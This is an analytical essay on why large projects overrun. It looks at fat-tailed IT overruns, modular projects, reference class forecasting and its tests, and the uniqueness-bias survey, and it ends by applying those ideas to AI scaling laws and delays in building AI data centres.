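The evidence that IT overruns have a fat tail is stronger than the evidence that their average is infinite. In the 2022 analysis, k was 1.3 for the tail as a whole, which gives a finite average. It fell below 1 only when the researchers started the tail at much larger overruns, between about 7 and 19 times the estimate, where they had fewer projects. Also, no real project can cost an infinite amount. In practice, one new disaster can shift the average of even a large sample, so an average from past projects is a poor basis for a budget.

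Project size does not explain the fat tail. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues split the IT projects into three groups by estimated cost, the tails were about equally fat. They also found no significant difference between short and long projects.

The proposed cause is interdependence, where a fault in one component forces changes in the components connected to it. A test of this idea simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each. In each run, one random component overran, and the overrun spread at full strength to every component that depended on it, then to the components that depended on those. The resulting costs followed a power law much like the one for real projects.

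The simulation is less persuasive than it sounds because it showed only that chain reactions could produce a fat tail, not that they produced this one. The researchers gave two components an extremely large number of connections, in line with earlier studies of real IT systems, and let the initial overrun reach 280 times the component's cost, the largest ratio in their data. The mechanism is still plausible, and it resembles the trouble chemical firms have when they connect proven process steps for the first time.

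Whether novelty makes IT projects risky is still unclear. The 2025 paper lists four existing explanations for the risk, including that IT is an immature field, and concludes that the data neither prove nor rule out any of them. It adds two more explanations, that IT projects tend to be designed for a single use and that managers tend to decide on them too quickly.

### The case for small repeated modules

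The opposite of a bespoke project is one made of many identical modules. A module is a unit whose parts connect tightly to each other but only loosely to other units, so a problem in one module tends to stay there. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) tested whether modular projects have smaller overruns, using 11,011 projects of 23 types. It measured cost overruns from the final decision to invest, adjusted for inflation. The table shows about half of the types.

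| Type of project | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
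| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

One study classed solar, transmission, wind and pipelines as modular and everything else as "other". The modular projects had an average overrun of 12%, against 54% for the rest. The tail parameter was 2.63 for the modular group and 0.97 for the others, which the study interprets as the difference between manageable and unpredictable risk.

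This test is close to circular. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how modular a project is, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues ranked the types by average overrun and labelled the four with the lowest overruns modular. Any group chosen that way will have lower overruns than the rest. The boundary is also hard to defend, because pipelines, which make up 71% of the modular group, do almost as well as roads.

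The other group is also unbalanced, because more than half of its projects are IT. Without them, the average overrun falls from 54% to about 33%. In its 2025 paper, the team found that only IT had a tail parameter of 1 or less, so the infinite average that the team attributes to all non-modular projects probably comes from IT alone.

The gap between 12% and 33% is still large. Sovacool and Ryu also found that solar, transmission and wind did well and nuclear did badly. This agreement matters because other researchers have criticised Flyvbjerg's data, although the two databases may share some projects.

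*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) gives reasons to expect modular projects to do better. Builders can apply what they learn on one unit to the next, and can test a few units before committing to the rest. Each unit is useful as soon as it is finished, whereas a dam that is 95% complete generates no electricity. Short projects also leave less time for outside events to interfere.

He illustrates the argument with a programme he helped plan in Nepal, which provided 20,000 schools and classrooms. The planners used three basic designs, depending on the slope of the site, and finished each batch of districts before moving to the next. The programme ended years ahead of schedule. Offshore wind is a more recent example. Construction of the London Array, which has 175 turbines, began in 2011 and took just over two years. An extension to the Walney wind farm, completed by 2018, took less than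 a year, and its 87 larger turbines have slightly more total capacity than the London Array.

There is also a statistical reason for repeated units to finish closer to plan. Suppose a crew installs 100 turbines one after another, and the time for each varies independently with a standard deviation of 30%. Quick installations offset slow ones, so the standard deviation of the total is 30% / √100, or 3%. A single large unit with the same uncertainty keeps the full 30%. The calculation fails when the units share a fault, because then all 100 are late together. Something like this may have happened to the four Chinese AP1000s, whose coolant pumps needed redesign.

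Modularity is therefore closely related to replication. A record-size solar farm, like a wind farm with more of the same turbines, differs from earlier ones in little but size, which is probably why larger solar farms did not have larger overruns.

Flyvbjerg chose his examples to illustrate the theory, and one of them is his own project, so they show how modularity could help but not how often it does. His main example of failure is Monju, a Japanese prototype reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. Construction began in 1986, and a fire shut the reactor down a few months after its inauguration in 1995. It generated electricity for about an hour in total before the government decided in 2016 to close it. Monju was bespoke, but it was also first-of-a-kind and technically very difficult, and one case can't show which of these caused it to fail.

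The AP1000 shows why the label "modular" should be applied with care. Its modules were built in factories, but they lacked the loose connections that would have contained a problem, so a fault in one held up the rest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also argue that nuclear power has generally become more expensive with experience, even in China. China's second series of AP1000-type reactors reached the early milestones in about half the time the first series took, but a reactor can become quicker to build without becoming cheaper.

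Flyvbjerg also recommends speed, partly because long schedules tend to go with cost overruns. But in *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems*, Greig, Techau and colleagues (2025) draw on the views of experienced practitioners to conclude that the rush encouraged by aggressive, time-limited incentives for clean energy may lead to worse estimates and more frequent delays. The two positions are compatible because Flyvbjerg opposes fast-tracking, in which construction begins before the designs are complete. In Nepal, the planners finished the designs before anyone started to build.

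### What the databases leave out

Project type is a poor proxy for novelty. Defence and aerospace projects, which often depend on new technology, had smaller average cost overruns than dams. The Olympic Games had the largest overruns of the types in the table, although stadiums are not a new technology. Like a first tram line, the Games are new mainly to the host city, and such novelty may matter more than many engineers assume.

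The year of construction is little better as a measure of experience. Sovacool and colleagues treated later projects as more experienced ones. They found that overruns fell clearly over time for transmission lines and slightly for wind and solar, but grew slightly for nuclear plants. Overruns for dams and fossil-fuel plants fell until the 1970s and then rose, perhaps because of new environmental controls or higher material costs. Sovacool and Ryu similarly found that learning reduced overruns after 1976 in modular technologies but not in nuclear or fossil-fuel plants. These trends describe whole industries, so they can misclassify individual projects. Vogtle 3 counts as experienced by its date, but it had a new design and a workforce that had never built a reactor.

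IPA's analysts count the new process steps in each project, which is rare. A similar count for dams, software and railways would let researchers compare a novel project with a familiar one of the same type and size. Without it, they can show that size explains less of the overrun than it seems to, but not how much of the rest is due to novelty.

Abandoned projects are missing from these databases too. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out terminated IT projects because organisations seldom track how such projects finally performed. A project with a completion date can also be a failure. For example, a database that treated inauguration as completion would count Monju as a completed project.

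Leaving out abandoned projects matters most when comparing pioneers with copies. In an invented example, owners start ten of each. All ten copies finish, 20% late on average. The owners abandon four of the pioneers when they are already 100% late, and the other six finish 40% late on average. A database of finished projects will show a gap of 20 percentage points between pioneers and copies. Counting the abandoned pioneers as 100% late, which understates their delay because they were still unfinished, raises the pioneers' average to 64% and the gap to 44 points. The database will understate the gap in this way whenever owners abandon pioneers more often than copies.

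## Forecasting from past projects when there is no close precedent

A planner can use records of past projects to forecast delays without knowing why those projects ran late. If most projects of one type took a third longer than planned, the next one probably will too, unless something has changed. Reference class forecasting applies this reasoning systematically and works best when many similar projects have already finished. A first-of-a-kind project has no such group, so its planner has to choose among imperfect comparisons.

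### From past delays to an uplift

Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and the UK Department for Transport adopted it for large projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar finished projects. It has to be large enough for statistics and close enough to the new project for a fair comparison.
2. Work out the distribution of their overruns.
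3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The distribution gives the uplift, the percentage that a planner adds to an estimate to bring the chance of exceeding it down to a chosen level:

Uplift for a chance c of overrun = the smallest x for which at least a share 1 − c of the class overran by x or less

A planner who accepts a 20% chance of overrun adds an uplift to the schedule equal to the overrun that 80% of past projects in the reference class did not exceed. The planner doesn't try to predict what will go wrong, because the past projects' completion dates already reflect strikes, bad soil and mistakes that nobody had foreseen. A planner with strong evidence that the new project is better or worse than the class can adjust the uplift, but each adjustment can reintroduce optimism.

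In 2012 the Hong Kong government commissioned a trial of the method on its major road projects. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, gathered records of 25 finished projects that each cost more than HK$100 million. Such projects pass through three stages. At Category C officials accept the project in principle, at Category B they earmark resources for it, and at Category A the legislature approves the money and the work can go out to tender. The team measured schedule overrun from each stage to completion.

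| Stage of the estimate | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance of overrun | Uplift for a 20% chance of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category C | 58% | 26% | 75% |
| Category B | 30% | 22% | 53% |
| Category A | 18% | 8% | 26% |

The uplift for a 50% chance is the median overrun. At Category C the average is more than twice the median because a few projects were extremely late.

Suppose officials accept a road in principle and plan to open it in six years. For an even chance of opening on time, they should announce 6 × 1.26, or about 7.6 years. To cut the chance of overrun to 20%, they should announce 6 × 1.75, or 10.5 years. These uplifts look large for a road because they cover design and public consultation as well as building, and more than half of a typical project's time passed before construction began.

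Organisations with many projects often accept a 50% chance of overrun on each budget, because savings on one project pay for overspending on another. The argument is weaker for schedules, because opening one road a year early does not help drivers waiting for a different road that is a year late.

The Hong Kong uplifts are based on very little data. The team had Category C schedules for 22 projects and dropped those that began before the government changed its estimating method in 1993, so the uplift for a 20% chance of overrun depends on the four or so projects with the largest overruns. Small reference classes leave a lot of uncertainty even when they are well chosen. With 25 past projects, an uplift intended to leave a 20% chance of overrun could easily leave a true chance between about 11% and 38%.

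Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested their reference class for cost, using 18 projects. They left out one project at a time, calculated the uplift from the others, and checked whether it would have covered the cost overrun on the omitted project. The uplift for a 50% chance of overrun covered nine of the 18 projects, and the uplift for a 20% chance covered 14. They take this as a sign that the class is robust.

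But this test could hardly have failed. When one number is removed from any set of 18 different numbers, the median of the remaining 17 is above it if it was among the nine lowest and below it if it was among the nine highest. The median therefore covers exactly nine of the 18. By the same reasoning, the 80th percentile covers 13 or 14. A real test would apply the uplifts to roads that Hong Kong finished afterwards.

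### Tests against ordinary estimates

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) uses records of real projects to compare reference class forecasting with common alternatives. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. The alternatives included Monte Carlo simulation, in which a planner gives each task a range of durations and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times, and earned value management, which projects the finishing date from the progress so far.

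*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote for the UK Department for Transport, reviews several other tests. In a study of 420 building projects in Turkey, the method gave the most accurate cost forecasts in the early stages. Two small studies of British offshore wind farms found that the method raised the probability of finishing on time and on budget, but this is weaker evidence because a longer schedule is always easier to keep. The consultancy maintains the database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's research, so it has an interest in the result.

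*Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) counts a dozen independent evaluations in favour of forecasting from past projects. But beating ordinary estimates doesn't show that the forecaster chose the right class of past projects. If projects take 30% longer than scheduled on average, adding any fixed percentage between 0 and 60 to every schedule will bring the average error closer to zero. A rough class can therefore be much better than none.

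The review by Oxford Global Projects concludes that the method outperforms others only if the projects in the class are similar to the new one, numerous enough, and large enough. A first-of-a-kind project usually fails the first condition and often the second. Most of the tests cover familiar types of project, such as buildings and dams, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs on a radically new one. The review also recommends combining the method with a detailed bottom-up estimate.

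*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, an account of a budgeting process that used the method, is more sceptical. It argues that biases are an unavoidable part of producing a cost estimate, so attempts to eliminate them are futile. This claim concerns how officials work together, and it doesn't contradict the evidence that uplifts make forecasts more accurate on average.

One failed forecast is weak evidence against forecasting from past projects. Critics point to Edinburgh's tram line, which cost more than a forecast that allowed a 20% chance of overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that about one in five such forecasts should fail, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimates anyway. The reply is fair, but it also means that nobody can judge the method without following up many forecasts and counting the failures.

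Uplifts can go out of date too. In 2012 a British transport official told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that the uplifts had come to exceed what projects needed. Cost control may have improved, in which case the older projects no longer resembled the new ones.

### The uniqueness survey

Planners often reject the outside view because they believe their project is unlike any other. Flyvbjerg calls the tendency to see projects this way uniqueness bias. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, tested whether it is associated with worse results. They collected the budgets and schedules of 1,365 finished IT projects from 34 organisations, then interviewed the leaders of 219 of them. Each leader rated, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that the project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Fifty-nine leaders (27%) gave a 7 or higher.

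Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra rating point was associated with about 5 percentage points more cost overrun (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 9). A second model gave a project rated 1 about a 1% chance of going at least 76% over budget, and a project rated 10 a 37% chance. *The Uniqueness Trap*, an article for managers by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, describes the 37% as the share of projects rated 10 that had such an overrun, but that figure is a prediction from the fitted curve.

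The survey found no relationship between uniqueness and schedule overrun. Among the 108 projects with schedule data, the rank correlation was 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.524). A sample of this size could miss a weak link but probably not a strong one. People who cite the survey as evidence that "unique" projects run late are therefore claiming more than it found.

The researchers also didn't measure how novel each project was. They compared the scope and start dates of the 59 projects with ratings of 7 or more with those of 6,219 others, and for every one they found a similar project in the same organisation or industry. They conclude that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated, but the check can't show that. They left out the 160 projects with lower ratings, and none of the 59 counted as unique, so actual uniqueness didn't vary among the projects they checked.

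The standard for a precedent was also low. For the projects rated 9 or 10, a similar project counted even if it took place at the same time. Five of the 59 were banks' projects to comply with new regulations, and other banks in the same countries were doing the same work. A bank in that position can exchange information with its competitors, but it can't base a forecast on how long their projects took, because those projects aren't finished.

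A yes-or-no check also misses differences of degree, since a project can have a precedent and still contain several parts that nobody has built before. The survey asked whether projects used innovative technology, but this was not among the five characteristics that correlated most reliably with a high uniqueness rating: complex processing, a plan with political motives, many unknowns in the design, shifting requirements, and an incremental approach. Leaders who called their projects unique may often have meant that they were difficult.

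The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The interviews took place after the projects had finished, so leaders whose projects went far over budget may have remembered them as unusual. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot rule this out. They still think that believing a project is unique probably causes overruns. One of their reasons is that uniqueness ratings also correlate with other features, such as unknowns in the design, though the leaders reported those in hindsight too.

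A third possibility is that difficulty might make a project both feel unique and cost more. The researchers report that none of the other characteristics helped predict extreme overruns once they accounted for perceived uniqueness. However, design unknowns had a separate effect in one of the models in their appendix (p = 0.039). To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to collect the ratings before work starts and then wait for the results.

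### Whether every project has a precedent

The advice to look for precedents doesn't depend on the survey's correlation. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argue that truly unique projects hardly exist, and that managers confuse what is new to them with what is new to everyone. At one global logistics company, a manager rated the installation of a standard warehouse system 10 out of 10 for uniqueness because nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before, although the company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places. They point out that even the Apollo programme drew on hundreds of earlier spaceflights, and that NASA's leaders at the time objected to people who treated it as exceptional.

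Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, disagrees, saying that the method is "not applicable" to radically different reactor designs. For these he recommends benchmarking, or examining how particular characteristics of projects affect their performance. He also thinks the method works poorly where there are too few comparable projects, such as in the decommissioning of nuclear plants. For other designs, he suggests comparing construction times instead of budgets, because costs need adjustment for inflation, financing and exchange rates.

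Flyvbjerg took the same position in 2004, when a Swedish official asked him to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear reactors. He said he couldn't help because hardly any reactors had been decommissioned anywhere. The official had noticed that consultants rated the cost risk of this work as lower than that of ordinary roads and railways, which made no sense. The official proposed using the transport data as a minimum, collecting money from the nuclear industry on that basis, and raising the figure as Sweden learned more. The government adopted the approach.

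The Swedish approach gave only a lower bound rather than a full distribution of outcomes, so it doesn't refute Locatelli. A planner can't read off a 20% chance of overrun from past projects that everyone agrees were easier. But the example shows that "not applicable" is too strong if the alternative is an estimate with no outside evidence.

The deeper disagreement is about why projects overrun. If the main cause is planners' optimism, it affects both a new type of reactor and a railway, so the record of one helps forecast the other. If the main cause is hidden engineering problems, a reference class of projects without those problems will give too small an uplift. The evidence partly supports both explanations. Even familiar projects such as roads run late, but overruns differ greatly between types of project, and projects with more new steps tend to have larger cost overruns.

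The AP1000 reactor at Sanmen 1 allows a rough check of forecasting from past projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, put the average schedule overrun of nuclear projects at 65%. Applying that average to Sanmen 1's 4.5-year plan would have given a forecast of 7.4 years. Construction took 9.4 years, so the adjustment would have removed more than half of the error, although the 65% average counts from the decision to build and the Sanmen figures count from first concrete.

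Similarity is also hard to define for ordinary projects. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers to identify what makes projects similar, which suggests that the answer isn't obvious. Narrow and broad classes can give very different forecasts. In the Oxford Global Projects report, 1,318 IT projects from around the world had a median schedule overrun of 0% and an 80th percentile of 58%. For the 36 British projects, the figures were 51% and 140%. To leave a 20% chance of overrun, a British project with a two-year plan would need a schedule of 3.2 years based on the world figures, or 4.8 years based on the British ones. The British class is closer to the project, but its 36 projects may not be representative.

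### The dispute over the overrun data

All of this assumes the records of past projects are sound. In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's best-known dataset, 258 transport projects that he and two colleagues published in 2002, and called the findings "fake news". Flyvbjerg and colleagues responded with a list of 14 statistical errors in the critique. Several points in the dispute affect how far a planner can trust an uplift.

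Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that the sample of 258 projects does not represent all transport projects, and that many of the records came from other researchers. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that they had said in 2002 that the sample was unrepresentative. They expect it to understate overruns, because organisations that keep good records probably also manage projects better. They add that larger samples, of 806 and later 2,062 projects, confirmed the results. The larger samples make a chance result unlikely, but they do not correct any selection bias they share with the original.

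The critics also object to measuring cost overrun from the budget decision makers approved, as Flyvbjerg does. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the contract price, which comes later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the right baseline depends on the question. They would use the contract price to judge contractors and the approved budget to judge whether decision makers had good information.

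The reply is convincing on this point, which matters when choosing an uplift. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that the most common mistake in reference class forecasts is to apply data from the contract stage to an earlier decision. In the Hong Kong figures, a planner at Category C who used the 26% uplift from Category A would believe that the chance of overrun was 20%, when it was 50% in the Category C data.

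The third disagreement is about causes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes in scope and the complexity of projects, and argue that error and lying are not the only possible explanations. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that honest errors should average out, yet 86% of the projects went over budget. They also cite planners who admitted in interviews that they had lowered estimates to win approval. The interviews are good evidence that some planners misrepresent costs. The statistical argument is weaker, since missing information also lowers honest estimates.

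In their literature review *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, Andalib and Mills (2026) think that the baseline explains much of the dispute. They suggest that bias, where it exists, mainly affects the early stages, before planners have defined the project. In 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns, costs rose by about 350% in the early phase and about 45% during implementation. In Sweden, where the government reviews infrastructure plans at three gates, the estimate at the last gate is usually close to the final cost.

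Hong Kong's road budgets fit this pattern better than its road schedules do. At Category A the median cost was within 1% of the estimate, yet nine out of ten projects finished late. Planners who have learned to estimate cost accurately may therefore still need an uplift for time.

Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) maintained in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that the data behind the optimism explanation contain methodological flaws. Outsiders can't settle the matter by reanalysing the data, because they aren't public. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui think they should be. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree in principle, but say that the organisations supplying the data often insist on confidentiality. A planner who buys an uplift from such a database therefore has to trust its owners' choice of projects.

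### Three ways to forecast a first attempt

A planner without a close precedent can build a reference class from other first attempts, even if they produced quite different things, because they share the novelty that worries the planner most. The 28 NASA programmes that Dubos and colleagues grouped by technology readiness are a class of this kind for schedules, and RAND's regression on pioneer chemical plants did something similar for cost.

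It is hard to find enough first-of-a-kind projects to form a reference class. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest a minimum of 20 to 30 projects, while the NASA data have about six at each level of readiness. The effect of novelty also varies by industry, as IPA found in oil refining. A class of finished projects leaves out the abandoned ones, so its forecasts are too optimistic. If there are too few first attempts to form a class, the planner can treat the record of an easier type of project as a minimum, as Sweden did.

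Another option is to divide the project into parts and find a class of similar past work for each. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend this where no direct comparison exists. A project leader at an international bank told them that many teams had thought their big IT programmes were unique until they broke the programmes into tasks. A team moving a live system could then ask people who had done such a move before, and a team needing a test environment could ask others how long theirs had taken.

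If the parts of a project follow one another, the planner can add up their average durations to get the average for the whole, but percentiles don't add up this way. If ten consecutive tasks each have enough spare time to leave a 20% chance of overrun, the total is usually more than the project needs for a 20% chance of overrun, because the tasks are unlikely to all run late together. If the parts run side by side, as with the instruments on a spacecraft, the slowest one sets the finishing date.

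The reference classes used to forecast by component contain no information about how the parts will work together. In IPA's chemical plants, new connections delayed start-up even when they joined proven steps. A forecast by component therefore needs a separate allowance for connecting and testing the parts, which is the allowance the planner is least likely to find data for.

When neither approach gives a usable figure, the planner can state a wide range and divide the commitment into stages. The funder first pays for the work that will remove the most uncertainty, such as a test of the newest component, and then agrees a date for the whole project. In Hong Kong, the uplift for a 20% chance of overrun fell from 75% to 26% between the first and last estimates, which suggests how much forecasts can narrow as planning advances. Part of that fall, though, may be due to bad news that had already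 arrived by the later date.

Staging works only if the funder is free to stop. It also helps if people don't treat the range as a target, since they tend to use up whatever allowance they receive. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest giving contract managers enough allowance for a 30% chance of meeting the target and project managers enough for 50%, while the funder holds back a reserve that raises the chance to 80%.

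### How the choice of class changes the answer

Suppose a company plans the first power station of a new type, a ring-shaped sea wall that traps the tide and releases it through turbines. Its engineers expect the work to take six years. The table applies average schedule overruns from the Flyvbjerg and Budzier report to that estimate, except in the last row, which uses the NASA figure for technology tested only in the laboratory.

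| Reference class | Average schedule overrun | Forecast for a six-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 0% | 6.0 years |
| Wind farms | 22% | 7.3 years |
| Hydroelectric dams | 42% | 8.5 years |
| Nuclear power plants | 65% | 9.9 years |
| NASA programmes at readiness level 4 | 78% | 10.7 years |

All five forecasts take the outside view, but they range from on time to almost five years late. Solar farms are the hardest class to defend because, unlike the project, they have no large structure that crews must finish before anything works. Like wind farms, the project uses many identical turbines, and like dams, it holds back water and depends on the ground beneath it. Nuclear plants have little in common with it except their scale and heavy regulation. The NASA programmes are the right comparison only if the company's turbines are at such an early stage.

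Forecasting by component makes the choice less arbitrary. Suppose the six years consist of four for the wall, one for installing the turbines and one for start-up. Applying the dam overrun to the wall gives 4 × 1.42, or about 5.7 years. Applying the wind overrun to the turbines gives about 1.2 years. Nobody has started up such a station, so the planner uses the chemical plants RAND studied, where start-up took twice as long as planned on average, and allows two years. The total is 8.9 years, an overrun of about 48%. Start-up accounts for a sixth of the planned time but about a third of the expected delay, and its estimate rests on the weakest comparison.

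The company's managers would probably prefer the wind class, and its lenders the nuclear one. Choosing a class after seeing its overruns lets in the optimism that the method is meant to remove, so both sides should agree on the class, and the reasons for it, before anyone looks up the figures. They can also wait to decide on the full project until the company has built a short stretch of wall and run one turbine at sea. If the stretch goes up at the planned speed, the dam class is probably too pessimistic for the wall. If it goes up more slowly, the lenders will know before they have paid for the rest.

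## How far the scaling of AI capability has behaved like replication

Companies that plan to train a larger AI model also have to choose a reference class. If the work mostly repeats what they have done before, solar farms may be a fair comparison, and the schedule needs little extra time. If it doesn't, a pioneer plant is a closer comparison.

The case for repetition rests on a regularity called a scaling law. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and its errors shrink steadily as developers add computing power, data and size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found roughly this relationship:

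Prediction error = constant × C^(−0.05)

Each doubling of C, the amount of computation used in training, cuts the error by about 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind, in which the company predicted GPT-4's final error from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

On this view, a lab gets a better model by repeating a procedure it has already run, with more chips and more data. The chips are mass-produced and installed in near-identical halls, much as a wind farm repeats the same turbine. A planner who accepts this argument would expect each gain to arrive roughly on schedule.

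But the formula predicts only how accurate a model will be once it is trained, not when the building, the chips and the model will be ready. Testing the claim requires planned and actual dates for all three.

### Build times at the largest sites

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, covers 13 large American data centres and dates their progress from satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimated that the sites would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. No site had reached a gigawatt when Epoch published this in November 2025, so every build time was partly a forecast.

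Epoch also forecast the month when each of five sites would pass one gigawatt, and its later data can be used to check those forecasts. The forecasts were for facility power, which includes cooling, while the later figures are for IT power, which covers only the computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google, and by 1.4 for most others. The table applies those factors to Epoch's IT power estimates for specific dates.

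| Site | Forecast for passing 1 GW | What the later estimates imply |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | Passed between 9 February and 23 March |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | Passed between early April and mid-June |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Probably still below in November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Probably still below in November |
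| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | At about 1 GW by early November |

Fayetteville and Prometheus were not among the three largest sites in November, so each had less than Abilene's 824 megawatts of IT power. If total power is 1.2 times IT power, each had less than 989 megawatts in total, which is short of a gigawatt. Epoch expects its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so any one of these sites could be on the other side of the gigawatt threshold. Still, random errors should have made some sites look early, and none does.

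Most of these are misses against Epoch's forecasts, and the companies may have had other dates in mind. Colossus 2 is the exception, because xAI itself projected 12 months. The site seems to have taken 14 to 16 months, an overrun of about 15% to 33%. That is close to the average overrun for wind farms, a familiar kind of project.

The record for IT power at a single data centre kept rising despite delays. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, from 237 megawatts to about 950.

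### Forecasts of delay

Two widely quoted estimates suggest a much worse record across the industry. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, tracked 777 data centres larger than 50 megawatts. Developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts, in about 140 projects, to open during 2026, and Sightline judged that 30% to 50% of that capacity was unlikely to open on time. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although such sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build. That is up to 69% of the total, so Sightline was already assuming that some developers would catch up.

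The other estimate comes from SynMax, a satellite analytics firm. In April, the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that almost 40% of American data centre projects were "at risk" of falling behind, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports expected delays of more than three months. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy all said their sites were on schedule.

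SynMax records when crews clear the land and when the first structure goes up, then estimates an opening date from the pace of completed sites. It does not consult permits or interview builders. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* gives dates for four units. The last column below gives schedule overrun, measured from the day SynMax saw the land cleared.

| Unit | Planned opening | SynMax's median estimate | Implied overrun |
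|---|---|---|---|
| CMH-02-1 | 30 June 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 52% |
| DC01 | 30 June 2026 | 20 April 2027 | 98% |
| CLT04 | 30 June 2026 | 12 December 2027 | 486% |
| CMH-02-2 | 31 December 2027 | 11 May 2027 | −35% |

The 486% overrun is a reason for caution about the data. Crews began clearing land for CLT04 only 109 days before its official opening date, when nobody can still have believed that date. Measuring against an outdated announcement produces an enormous overrun even if nothing unexpected happens on site. SynMax also chose these units to illustrate delay, though it included one that is running early.

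Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, make a similar complaint about Sightline. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data centre forecasts. They argue that Sightline mostly tracks publicly announced projects, which skews its sample towards speculative sites by inexperienced developers. A landowner can announce a gigawatt with no customer, finance or equipment on order. One Texas project, announced in June 2025 with a first phase due in early 2026, was still looking for a developer and a tenant. SemiAnalysis leaves such projects out of its 2026 forecast. Over six months, that forecast moved by only about 1% for sites that the biggest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

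This is a good objection to reading "half of capacity" as half of the serious projects, but it doesn't show that serious projects finish on time. A stable forecast means that SemiAnalysis had already allowed for the delays it expected, and the developers' own dates may have been much earlier.

There are also fewer estimates than headlines. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), which was funded by the commodities broker Marex, takes its figure for late 2026 projects from Sightline. A July story, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), attributes the same counts to a firm called Currence.

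Ansar and colleagues add comparisons in which regions received between 38% and 70% of the capacity that forecasters expected. Some of these overstate the shortfall. The 52% for Europe's core markets comes from comparing nine months of openings with a full year's forecast, and at the same pace the year would have ended near 70%. The 38% for Asia comes from dividing the openings in 2024 by an average yearly rate for the whole period to 2030, even though people expect the market to grow.

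The most reliable figure in this debate is a count of past outcomes. Of 110 large projects due to open in 2025, 26% were late, according to Latitude Media. Even so, a record of nearly six gigawatts opened that year.

### Outcomes during 2026

Nobody can score the 2026 forecasts until the year ends, but some results are in. The Financial Times counted at least 47 large American data center projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that officials had refused, by mid-October, according to 정 (2026), *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. The count leaves out smaller projects and gives no total for large ones, so it can't be turned into a rate.

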